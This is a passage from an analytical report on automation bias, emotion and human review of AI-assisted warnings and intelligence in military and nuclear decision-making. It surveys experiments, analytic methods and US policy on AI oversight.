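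The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. The researchers suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw for themselves. The researchers had also told the trainees beforehand that the labels could be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore them.

The trainees did not always judge well by sight. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, they imply that in the sharper footage of one series the trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he carried a camera. This would mean that they shot someone who posed no threat in most of the camera clips. A correct label could have prevented many of those errors, but the experiment detected no benefit.

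*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues), a longer report on the same project, limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which operators feel confident in what they see. The camera clips suggest that operators can feel confident when they are wrong.

With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. For correct labels in the sharper footage of the other series, the estimate was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, which is consistent with odds of a correct decision anywhere from more than a quarter below average to more than three times the average. The result is better evidence against a very large effect than for no effect.

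### What time pressure changes

The aircraft experiments cannot show the effect of time pressure alone, because their difficulty levels changed both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) varied the time limit separately in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. At the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, 36 cadets and officers played drone operators deciding whether to attack. They had 15 seconds to decide in some blocks and 4 seconds in others, with and without AI advice.

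Participants attacked in about 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified an attack, 2% of those that clearly ruled it out, and 60% of the dilemmas, where people could die whether or not the participant attacked. Scenario type is the only influence on attack rates that the researchers report. They had expected people to rely more on the AI under a shorter time limit, but the attack rates do not show this.

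Participants felt less responsible when they had AI advice or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 75.2 alone to 69.1 with advice, and from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4 seconds. Salatino and colleagues say the effect of time supports the idea that haste leads to over-reliance. Their data do not show this, because they do not report how often participants followed wrong advice, and a person can feel less responsible and still make the same choice. The finding could matter more in real work if reviewers who feel less responsible gradually check less, but a single session cannot test that.

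Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on how time pressure affects reliance on automated advice. According to Salatino and colleagues, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) asked people to assign unmanned vehicles to missions with automated advice, and participants noticed fewer of the machine's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people search X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds. Salatino and colleagues emphasise that participants agreed with many of the computer's wrong recommendations, while a 2026 paper on pathology cites the same experiment as evidence that people relied on the computer less when time was short. Both descriptions could be accurate, because people can follow a machine less often overall and still accept many of its errors.

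The most useful measurement comes from the pathology paper *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate in view. In each session they judged half the images under time pressure. The AI improved their accuracy overall and made time pressure less harmful than it had been when they worked alone. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right when working alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

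Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. A common measure of how far advice moves people helps to explain how both can be true:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, and a pathologist first estimates this correctly but then sees an AI estimate of 70%. If the pathologist gives the advice a weight of 0.3, the final estimate is 49%, an error of 9 percentage points. If time pressure raises the weight to 0.5, the final estimate is 55% and the error grows to 15 points. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people gave outside advice an average weight of about 0.3. Using a related statistical model, they found that the experts in their own study gave the AI's estimate nearly as much influence as their own first estimate, and more when time was short.

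A choice between attacking and not attacking can hide such a shift, because giving the machine's advice slightly more weight changes the decision only if it moves someone across the threshold. The Belgian experiment could therefore have missed an effect that showed up in percentage estimates. Warning work often resembles pathology more than drone operations in this respect. An analyst who raises the estimated chance of an attack from 20% to 40% after seeing a machine's figure has not made a wrong yes-or-no decision, but the commander who reads the higher figure may act on it.

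Experience seems to offer some protection, as more experienced experts relied less on the AI. So did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. But experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in a machine-assisted conclusion is weak evidence that they have checked it.

### Why the results differ

The experiments gave people advice at different points and offered them different ways to check it.

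| Study | When the advice arrived | What participants could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | After a first answer | The picture, in the easier rounds |
| Shereshevsky | With the proposed strike | More detailed information, for some participants |
| Dobos and colleagues | During the video | The video itself |
| Salatino and colleagues | After the facts, before the decision | The facts of the scenario |
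| Rosbach and colleagues | At least two weeks after a first estimate | The image |

Part of the difference is probably that the Australian trainees could see the stranger's hands and decide without the label, while the Israeli personnel had to rely on what others told them about a target, which made the source more important. Most written intelligence is closer to the Israeli case, because its readers cannot see the cargo or the launchers.

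The harm each kind of error would do also matters. When officers are deciding whether to strike, the cautious response to doubt is to refuse, which looks like algorithm aversion. For a Patriot crew facing a reported missile, caution can mean believing the machine. The Israeli result is therefore weak evidence that officers would also distrust a machine's warning of an attack.

The machine's accuracy also differs between the laboratory and real work. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time if the random assignment was even, and an army would not keep a system that performed so badly. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. The error rates measured in the laboratory may therefore be lower than the rates for a trusted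 system in daily use.

Users of a more accurate system can show more automation bias and still make fewer mistakes. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases and its users, who trust it because of its record, accept 60% of the errors. They make six mistakes. If another system is wrong in 500 of 1,000 cases and its wary users accept only 18% of the errors, they make 90. This is why accurate systems are worth having. The danger is that the six mistakes reach the commander almost unchallenged, and one of them may concern a missile attack.

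### Remedies

A popular proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This gives them something to compare with the advice and makes a disagreement hard to overlook. All the participants in the aircraft experiments judged first, yet members of the public still followed nearly a fifth of the wrong AI advice in the easier rounds. These experiments cannot show whether judging first helped, because no comparison group saw the advice before answering. The pathologists had also made their own estimates weeks earlier, and seeing the AI's figure still moved their later estimates towards it. On this evidence, judging first does not remove the problem, though it may reduce it.

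The method also takes time and works only on material that a person can judge unaided. An analyst can look at a photograph for a minute before the software adds its labels, but nobody can form an independent view of several thousand intercepts in an hour. A reviewer would have to judge a sample or the few items that matter most.

Explanations have a mixed record. Added information closed the gap in the Israeli study, but Romeo and Conti warn in a 2025 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. They found that the most effective designs make users question the output and verify it independently. These findings are compatible if "explanation" refers to different kinds of information. A statement that the system is 94% confident because the vehicle resembles a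 launcher mainly repeats the claim more persuasively, while the original photograph lets the reviewer discover that the vehicle is a farm truck.

Warning people that the machine makes mistakes is easy, but Dobos and colleagues warned all their trainees, so their experiment cannot show what difference the warning made. A specific warning should work better than a general one, because it need not lower trust in correct advice. If testers know that a program often mislabels cameras as rifles in poor light, they can tell gunners to look again in those conditions and rely on the labels elsewhere.

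Reviewers could also ask an adversarial question before accepting a finding, such as what else would produce the same evidence. For the ship report, one answer would have been that ordinary industrial pumps look much the same on a cargo list. None of the experiments described here tested such questions, though a test would be fairly simple to run. If 18% of participants follow wrong advice without the question, researchers would need roughly 220 independent decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 9% with the question.

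### From labels to written reports

The participants in these experiments received a label, a number, a recommendation or details of a proposed strike. None of the experiments studied how people check a summary written by a language model, so their error rates do not transfer directly to cases like the ship report. A label is right or wrong as a whole, but a report may contain 20 claims of which one is false. A reader who checks three claims at random has a 15% chance of including the false one, and may reasonably start to trust the rest of the report if all three are accurate.

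Seeing a figure first probably influences intelligence analysts too, because it influenced pathologists with years of training even when they had the image in front of them. An analyst who reads "nuclear components" before opening the manifest may interpret an ambiguous entry as nuclear-related.

Researchers could test this with working analysts and a set of reports, some accurate and some with one planted error. They could present the same text as the work of a colleague or of a language model, attach the sources or leave them out, and allow ten minutes or an hour. They would also need to record which sources the analysts opened, because an analyst who rejects a false report without checking its sources may just distrust AI, and would probably reject a true report as well.

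## Experiments on fear, expectation and ambiguous threats

People's mood and their beliefs about the adversary affect how they read a warning, as does advice from a machine. Researchers have varied mood and beliefs in experiments where the signal was hard to read. Most participants were students or members of the public, but a few studies tested working intelligence analysts.

### Anger and harmless objects

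Jolie Baumann and David DeSteno, psychologists at Northeastern University, asked people to judge very quickly whether the person in each of a series of photographs was holding a gun or a harmless object. Participants had first written an essay that put them in a particular mood. Northeastern's *3Qs* interview with Baumann mentions happiness, anger, sadness and disgust. In four experiments, angry participants were more likely to mistake everyday objects, such as wallets and cameras, for guns, but no more likely to mistake guns for harmless objects.

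Anger increased mistakes in only one direction, whereas distraction should have increased them in both. Unpleasant moods in general did not produce the effect either, so Baumann and DeSteno concluded that anger itself works as a cue that something threatening is nearby. When they changed how strongly participants expected to see guns, the bias changed too, so anger seems to work partly through expectation. This is mildly encouraging, because new information can correct an expectation more easily than a mood.

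In two later experiments, the bias appeared in participants who both thought about anger and felt unpleasantly agitated. Those who did only one of these did not differ significantly from a control group.

Bill Lewinski, head of the Force Science Institute, which studies police use of force, called the original research solid. But in an article from the institute's newsletter, carried by the police news site Police1, he cautioned against applying it too broadly to shootings by officers.

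### Lower thresholds and poorer perception

More false alarms can mean that observers see less well. It can also mean that they see as well as before but need less evidence before answering "gun". Signal detection theory, which researchers first developed for problems such as reading radar screens, separates the two. It uses the hit rate, which is the share of real threats that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless objects that the observer reports as threats:

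d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that the observer is better at telling threats from harmless objects. A negative c means that the observer leans towards reporting a threat. The observers in this table are invented:

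| Observer | Threats reported | Harmless objects reported as threats | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Lower threshold | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Poorer perception | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

The observer with the lower threshold and the observer with poorer perception raise equally many false alarms, but the first misses 7% of real threats and the second misses 31%. An inquiry that counted only false alarms could not distinguish between them.

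Wormwood, Lynn and colleagues (2016) used these measures with people from the Boston area after the 2013 marathon bombing. The 81 participants had to "shoot" armed figures on a screen and spare unarmed ones. Beforehand, some saw pictures of the bombing with grim music and text, some saw the same pictures with uplifting music and text, and others saw no such pictures. Those who saw the grim version shot more unarmed figures, apparently because they had become worse at telling guns from other objects. This decline was greatest among the people most affected by the bombing. The groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so the study needs repeating before anyone relies on its details.

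The results of the anger experiments look more like a lower threshold for seeing threats, since the extra errors went in one direction. This difference affects what a commander should do. If a crew has become too ready to see threats, requiring a second sign of hostility before anyone fires should reduce false alarms without causing the crew to miss many more real attacks. If the crew can no longer tell threats from harmless objects, the same rule would make it miss even more real attacks, so it would be better to relieve the crew or give it a clearer display.

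A low threshold can also be the right one. To keep the total expected harm as small as possible, an observer should set

c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(P(harmless) × harm from a false alarm) ÷ (P(threat) × harm from a miss)]

If threats and harmless objects are equally common, and missing a threat does 2.7 times as much harm as a false alarm, an observer with a d′ of 2 should set the threshold c at about −0.5. The observer with the lower threshold in the table does this. The resulting false-alarm rate is 31%, which an outsider might mistake for panic if they saw only that figure.

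### Fear and anger have opposite effects on perceived risk

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues tested how fear and anger affected the way 973 Americans judged risk. Some participants received material designed to make them more afraid, and others received material designed to make them angrier. Fear raised their estimates of the risk of terrorism and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. The fear and anger that people already felt before the experiment had the same associations with their judgments and plans.

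Lerner's explanation is that frightened people feel uncertain and powerless, whereas angry people feel certain and in control. Her findings can be reconciled with Baumann and DeSteno's, in which anger made people see more guns, because the participants answered different questions. Someone can be quick to see a weapon in a stranger's hand and still be confident of surviving the encounter.

If both effects hold for military officers, an angry officer may identify a threat too readily and underestimate the danger of acting on it. A frightened officer may overestimate the threat but prefer precautions, such as moving ships out of range. Neither set of experiments tested this combination, and real crews are usually angry and afraid at once.

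### Beliefs about a rival state

An analyst interpreting another country's troop movements faces a different kind of ambiguity, because the troops are plainly there but their purpose is unclear. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, published in the Journal of Politics, describes the security dilemma, in which a state misperceives another's defensive behaviour as offensive. Many scholars and commentators think leaders could avoid this mistake by looking at events from the other side's point of view.

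Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, published in 2024, and found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both publics. Taking the other side's perspective helped less than many scholars had expected, and it could backfire when people felt the rival threatened their country's identity or goals.

Perspective-taking can backfire because people who already think a rival is aggressive will imagine an aggressive plan when they put themselves in its place, and may end up more worried than before. The KGB's analysts did something similar in RYAN when they assumed that the United States might be inclined to attack if it gained decisive superiority. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns that using perspective-taking to correct misperception carries risks.

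Researchers rarely know what a foreign government intends, so these experiments can seldom show whether perspective-taking made people's judgments of those intentions more accurate. They can measure only whether people became more or less hostile. The gun experiments don't have this weakness, because researchers know whether each photograph shows a gun or a wallet.

Some researchers have used games, in which they can count hostile moves. In one experiment, 127 American adults watched real CNN interviews that presented economic ties with China either more positively or more negatively. Those who saw the negative version grew angrier about China's rise and launched more pre-emptive strikes against Chinese opponents. The positive version reduced such strikes against Chinese opponents but not Japanese ones. Most strikes were defensive, made out of concern about what the opponent might do. In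 another experiment, on whether states can reassure one another, players cooperated much less often than the theory predicted, and reassurance depended heavily on initial trust.

Warnings usually reach a group. Kertzer and colleagues ran a large experiment in which individuals or small groups judged how determined an adversary was and then received new information. Groups initially judged the adversary more determined than individuals did, and they changed their view less afterwards. Determination is not the same as a plan to attack, but the finding matters for command posts and warning conferences, where people often discuss a first report before better evidence arrives. If they agree early, they may find it harder to change their minds together than each would alone.

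### Testing a method for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies teach their analysts techniques to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports an existing belief. A well-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks how well each item fits each explanation. The aim is to rule explanations out, so evidence that fits all of them equally well doesn't help, however striking it looks.

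Controlled tests give little support to the claim in Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* that its eight-step method is a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without the technique (ACH) on a problem whose correct probabilities the researchers knew. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. Analysts using ACH were also less likely to take account of base rates, a serious drawback in warning work, where threats are usually rare.

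Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, reported other results from the same experiment. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group was slightly more accurate. Since the same analysts took part, the two papers count as one piece of evidence against the method. Martha Whitesmith found further evidence against it in a separate 2019 test, in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people received the evidence.

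A simple statistical correction worked better. Analysts often give probabilities that do not add up to 100%. For example, chances of 60%, 40% and 20% for three rival explanations total 120%, and dividing each by 1.2 brings them to 50%, 33% and 17%. Mandel and colleagues corrected such inconsistencies with a more elaborate method and then combined the analysts' judgements, which cut the average error by 61%. However, combining judgements does not correct an error that all the analysts share.

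The table layout used in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) may contribute to the method's problems. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found that people showed less confirmation bias when the hypotheses were in the rows and the evidence in the columns, the reverse of the usual layout. Critics also argue that marking each item of evidence separately discourages analysts from asking whether two items depend on each other, so a copied report could count twice.

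The same paper gives reason to doubt that the bias is common among professionals. Most of the 62 Dutch military analysts in its second study did not show it, and they paid attention to how credible the evidence was. That is reassuring, but the study was a written exercise, without the career pressures or the months of commitment to one view that analysts face at work.

ACH may help a reviewer even if it does little for the analyst. Heuer recommended it partly because it leaves a record of what the analyst considered. A reviewer with such a record for the Chinese ship's cargo could have checked whether "ordinary industrial equipment" was among the explanations considered.

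### Acting as president during an apparent attack

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built a virtual-reality simulation of a nuclear warning. They named it after the "biscuit", the card with the codes that identify the president. They recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington in the autumn of 2021, according to *The Nuclear Biscuit* from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

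The participant puts on a headset, takes the role of president and learns that a nuclear attack is apparently on its way. The participant has only minutes to decide whether to launch America's land-based missiles before the attack can destroy them. The project page quotes a newspaper's figure of 15 minutes, while Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, mentions seven. Advisers present three options. A Guardian report republished as ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’* says the experience ends when a military aide displays the launch codes, without showing the participant what happens next.

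Riles says that two-thirds of participants chose to launch, even when they had heard that the information was uncertain or the alarm might be false. Kütt had earlier told the Guardian that "only very few decided not to respond", which suggests fewer than the one-third implied by Riles's figure. However, Kütt was describing only the participants up to that point, and the two statements may also count different groups.

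*Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (Weiner, 2024) describes the research as one experiment and two controlled observations, and argues that the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally. Neither this summary nor the project page gives the number of participants. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of participants' actions and follow-up interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit*, so other researchers should be able to check the conclusions.

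A high launch rate does not by itself show that people decided irrationally, since someone who believed the attack was real might have had reasons to retaliate. A stronger test would give some participants good evidence of an attack and others poor evidence. If both groups launched equally often, the participants would have ignored the quality of the evidence. The published summaries include no such comparison.

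Participants in a simulation about nuclear war also have good reason to expect a nuclear war. Unlike the American duty officers of 1980, they have not been through a series of false alarms.

The choice of options seems to have mattered too. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a later survey experiment by Weiner in which more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was listed as an option than when they saw only different levels of nuclear attack. Weiner noted that some of those who would otherwise have picked the attack with the fewest deaths switched to not launching. A president can always refuse, but these participants apparently did not think of it unprompted. The launch rate in the simulation may therefore partly reflect the three options participants were given.

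*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a study of 2,957 American adults, found a related effect. Participants read about a war with Iran that the United States was expected to win on the ground. They chose between continuing the ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or two million civilians. Later they saw all three options together, and some who had rejected a nuclear strike chose the smaller one as the lesser evil. Every participant answered the two questions in that order, so part of the change could come from being asked twice. The scenario also included no uncertain warning, so the study bears on how advisers present a decision rather than whether leaders believe an alarm.

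Pogrebna and Paul, in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, describe a workshop that came closer to current practice. Military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers used a prototype simulation that presented uncertain information alongside input from an AI system. Such a workshop can help researchers decide what to test, but it cannot measure how often people would make a given mistake.

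### From students to crews and leaders

Research on how people respond to nuclear weapons is thin. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, searched for studies published since the Cold War and found 256 that met their criteria, many of them scattered and one-off. Often, nobody has repeated the studies that produced surprising results.

Leaders may resemble the public more than critics of such research assume. In 2022 Kertzer published an analysis of 162 experimental treatments tested on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists had overstated the differences in how the two groups make decisions. This supports applying the findings about listed options to presidents, who face a nuclear decision with almost no practice. It is much weaker evidence about trained crews. The West Point cadets who identified aircraft,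 for instance, followed wrong advice less often than the public did.

Emotion could affect a crew less or more than it affects people in the laboratory. A console shows altitude as a number, which is harder for an angry person to misread than a blurred object in a photograph. But writing an essay about a bad memory arouses weaker emotion than an hour under fire, and the petty officer on the Vincennes reported a descent when his display should have shown a climb. No ethical experiment could reproduce his fear, but researchers could add signal-detection measures to ordinary military simulator exercises, where instructors already know which targets are hostile.

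The finding on groups may carry over best to professional teams, since it does not depend on a lack of expertise. In these teams, a first impression is probably harder to challenge when it comes from a senior officer. That is still a guess, which an experiment with real watch teams could test.

### When fear is justified

Most of these experiments treat fear and suspicion as sources of error, but sometimes the threat is real. On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and more than 2,500 Israelis died in the war that followed. Israeli military intelligence had seen both armies massing on the borders but judged an attack unlikely. It believed Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not fight without Egypt.

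The belief rested on good intelligence from inside Egypt, and it had held up that spring, when Israel raised its readiness after earlier warnings and no attack came. By October, analysts were explaining the Egyptian build-up as an exercise. They also knew that Soviet families were hurriedly leaving Egypt and Syria. The troop movements fitted either an exercise or a war, but the families' departure fitted a war much better. Analysts using ACH are supposed to look for exactly this kind of difference, whatever the method's record in trials.

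Governments set their thresholds differently for this reason. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missed warnings. China's leaders doubted that their early-warning systems could detect a sudden strike on their nuclear forces, which is partly why China has invested in AI decision support. Under signal detection theory, a country that could lose its whole deterrent through one miss has reason to accept more false alarms, though its rivals also bear the consequences of those alarms.

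Israel's leaders had similar reasons to hesitate. They feared that calling up the reserves would be expensive and might look like preparation for an Israeli attack. Firm warning arrived early on 6 October, only hours before the war began, and most reservists were still at home when it did.

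## Rules and procedures for human review

After the surprise attack of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small department whose officers argue against the prevailing assessment. Such a rule makes doubt part of someone's job rather than leaving it to an officer who happens to find a report odd. Many American rules affect the people who review intelligence, targets and warnings, but few cover how to check a machine's findings, and the White House withdrew some of those in June 2026.

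### Standards for intelligence reports

The main American standard for written analysis is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015 and amended slightly in 2022. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain how uncertain their main judgements are, consider alternatives, and separate reported information from their own assumptions. Words for probability have fixed ranges, so "likely" means 55 to 80%. A companion directive, number 206, requires source citations in most finished analysis.

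A line such as "launchers at the coastal site, high confidence" would fall short of these standards. A better version is "A photograph taken on Tuesday shows four long vehicles under netting. They are likely to be missile launchers, because two intercepts place a missile unit nearby." The second version shows the reader which sources to check and which step is the analyst's inference.

Directive 203 is older than today's chatbots and has no separate rules for them. It does require analysts to describe their methods, so an analyst who followed it carefully would have disclosed that a chatbot had identified the Chinese ship's cargo. But the directive governs finished analysis, while raw reports from the field follow other rules. Whether the ship report was finished analysis or a raw report is not public.

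The standards also mostly describe what a good report contains, so a language model can supply all of it and appear to comply without following them. Agencies grade samples of their reports against the directive, usually after release. This can improve the next year's reports, but it comes too late for a boarding party that has to act on a report right away.

### The rule on labelling and its withdrawal

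In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 and a framework for the use of AI in national security. The framework barred agencies from circulating reports based solely on AI output without a warning that readers would recognise. The word "solely" left a large gap, because an analyst who had changed a few sentences could argue that the rule no longer applied.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced that memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds both the earlier memorandum and its "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. If so, the labelling rule was probably still in force when the ship report circulated that spring but had been rescinded by the time the public heard of the incident.

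*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, describes the change as the removal of guardrails. That is fair for the old rules, which the president withdrew before their replacements existed. The new memorandum does require testing of AI systems, and it gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a new policy on their use and a classified annex. Either could contain a labelling rule. But according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the experts CNN quoted later that month still described different parts of the government using different tools under different orders, with no single standard for verifying the output.

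The Pentagon already has a stricter rule for computer code written by AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, programmers must treat such code as unverified input. A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security, and teams must record which models and versions they used. Code is easier to check than a claim about a cargo, because programmers can run it and see whether it works. Intelligence reports therefore call for more care, and the rule would be easy to adapt to them.

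The Department of Homeland Security, whose AI policy also covers its intelligence offices, has moved towards looser rules. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a revised directive that requires human oversight only when an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects. The department's chief AI officer can waive this requirement, within the law and government-wide policy. An analyst may regard an AI-generated report as one input among many, and so not subject to required oversight, although it later becomes the main reason for an operation.

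### Rules on the use of force

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised publicly in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Operators must be able to understand the display, see the system's status and switch functions off. This would have helped the Patriot commander who did not realise that his order would let the battery fire.

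Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. A person still makes the selection, at least formally, when using such software. An officer who accepted a recommended target after 20 seconds would still have selected it, and the directive sets no minimum for how much the officer must examine first.

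NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. News coverage up to early December shows no announcement of a new version, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publicity. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could lead to a major change in autonomous weapons policy. The order does not require the update to cover decision-support systems. The older categories are also in dispute, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

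American doctrine may already be changing to let AI initiate actions while people supervise. A Russian news item carried by Mail.ru describes new US military principles that would allow this, but the item is second-hand and gives little detail. It also includes a Pentagon official's assurance that current systems do not select and strike targets by themselves.

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 favors speed. According to Campbell, Hegseth's memo told the department to become "AI-first". The plan was to remove barriers and give about three million people access to the tools. News accounts describe who should get them and how quickly, but mention no rule on how much time a reviewer should have.

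The broadest commitment on training is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of other states have endorsed. It calls on states to train people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and does not specify how much training is required, so a state could meet this clause with anything from an hour of slides to a month of exercises.

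NSPM-11 also ordered an AI curriculum for national security staff by early October, covering what current systems can and cannot do. The curriculum is useful background, but an analyst who knows that chatbots invent facts cannot tell from that whether a particular cargo entry is real. Among the West Point cadets, general background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

### Control of the launch and control of the warning

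In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, welcomes the growing consensus on this point but thinks it distracts from a harder problem. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once directed Project Maven, worries about false confidence in the information that leaders receive before they decide. The main texts differ in how much of the process they cover:

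| Text | What people must control | Does it reach the warning? |
|---|---|---|
| British, French and US paper to the UN, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision | Yes, though it does not mention AI |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nothing on nuclear weapons; an early draft had the 2022 wording | No |
| Framework under Memorandum 25, October 2024 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | Yes, until its apparent withdrawal in June 2026 |
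| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision | Not directly |

A president with complete control of the launch order can still start a war because of a false report, so the word "informing" matters. When the United States dropped that word from the draft declaration, and later withdrew the framework, it lost the wording that would have covered a false warning of 1,400 missiles.

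Even the broader wording would not specify what a duty officer should check. During the false alarm of 3 June 1980, bomber crews started their engines even though people were involved at every step. Participants at a workshop in February 2025 noted that four of the five main nuclear powers had made political statements on human control, but that nobody had agreed what these meant in practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on the workshop, states that participants also knew of no agreed American method for judging a proposal to add AI to nuclear systems.

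### Better detection and more time

Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of sensors, links and command posts through which a government receives warnings and sends orders. The American network has more than 200 components. Participants in the workshop said that AI was already used in early warning, while Shanahan wrote a few months later that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into such systems. They probably meant different things by "AI". The workshop report includes programs that merge data by fixed rules, which command posts have used for decades, while the present argument is mostly about systems that learn from data.

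Supporters expect these newer systems to search far more satellite, radar and intercept data than people can, and so detect an attack sooner and give leaders more time. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, presents this case while also taking the risks seriously. General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decisions while keeping the technology subordinate to people. Some workshop participants added that a machine could offset human bias, a reasonable hope given how crews have misread ambiguous signals.

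Better detection would be valuable, but attacks are so rare that most alarms would probably still be false even if AI cut a sensor's false alarms from one every 1,000 days to one every 10,000.

Such an improvement would also be hard to prove. To be 95% sure that the false alarm rate was below one in 10,000 days, engineers would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Simulations are faster, but they contain only the conditions that somebody thought of. The designers of the Soviet satellite system, for example, had not allowed for sunlight on high clouds.

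Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, make the critics' case most fully. They argue that a good average record cannot show whether a system is right this time, that learning systems make strange errors that a person would easily avoid, and that nobody can readily see how the system reached its answer. Officers therefore have to check each warning, and the checking may use up the time that the machine saved:

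net time gained = time saved in producing the warning − extra time spent checking it

If AI produces an assessment in one minute instead of four, but officers need five extra minutes to confirm that it is right, the leader has two minutes less than before.

The argument depends on whether reviewing a warning from machine learning takes extra time. Officers at NORAD had to ask the radar sites what they were detecting whichever computer had raised the alarm, and that call would take no longer if the computer used machine learning. They also did not need to understand the faulty chip to learn that no missiles were coming. Opacity therefore does little harm when a second type of sensor can provide a check in time. The critics are right about cases where no such check is available, because officers could then only examine how the computer produced the warning, and a few minutes is not enough for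 that.

Supporters can argue that AI might detect preparations for an attack before any missile is launched, which could add hours or days. This is a stronger argument about time than faster processing. But preparations are much harder to interpret than launches, as RYAN's officers found with parking lots and blood drives, so people would have more time to check a warning but be less sure what the evidence meant.

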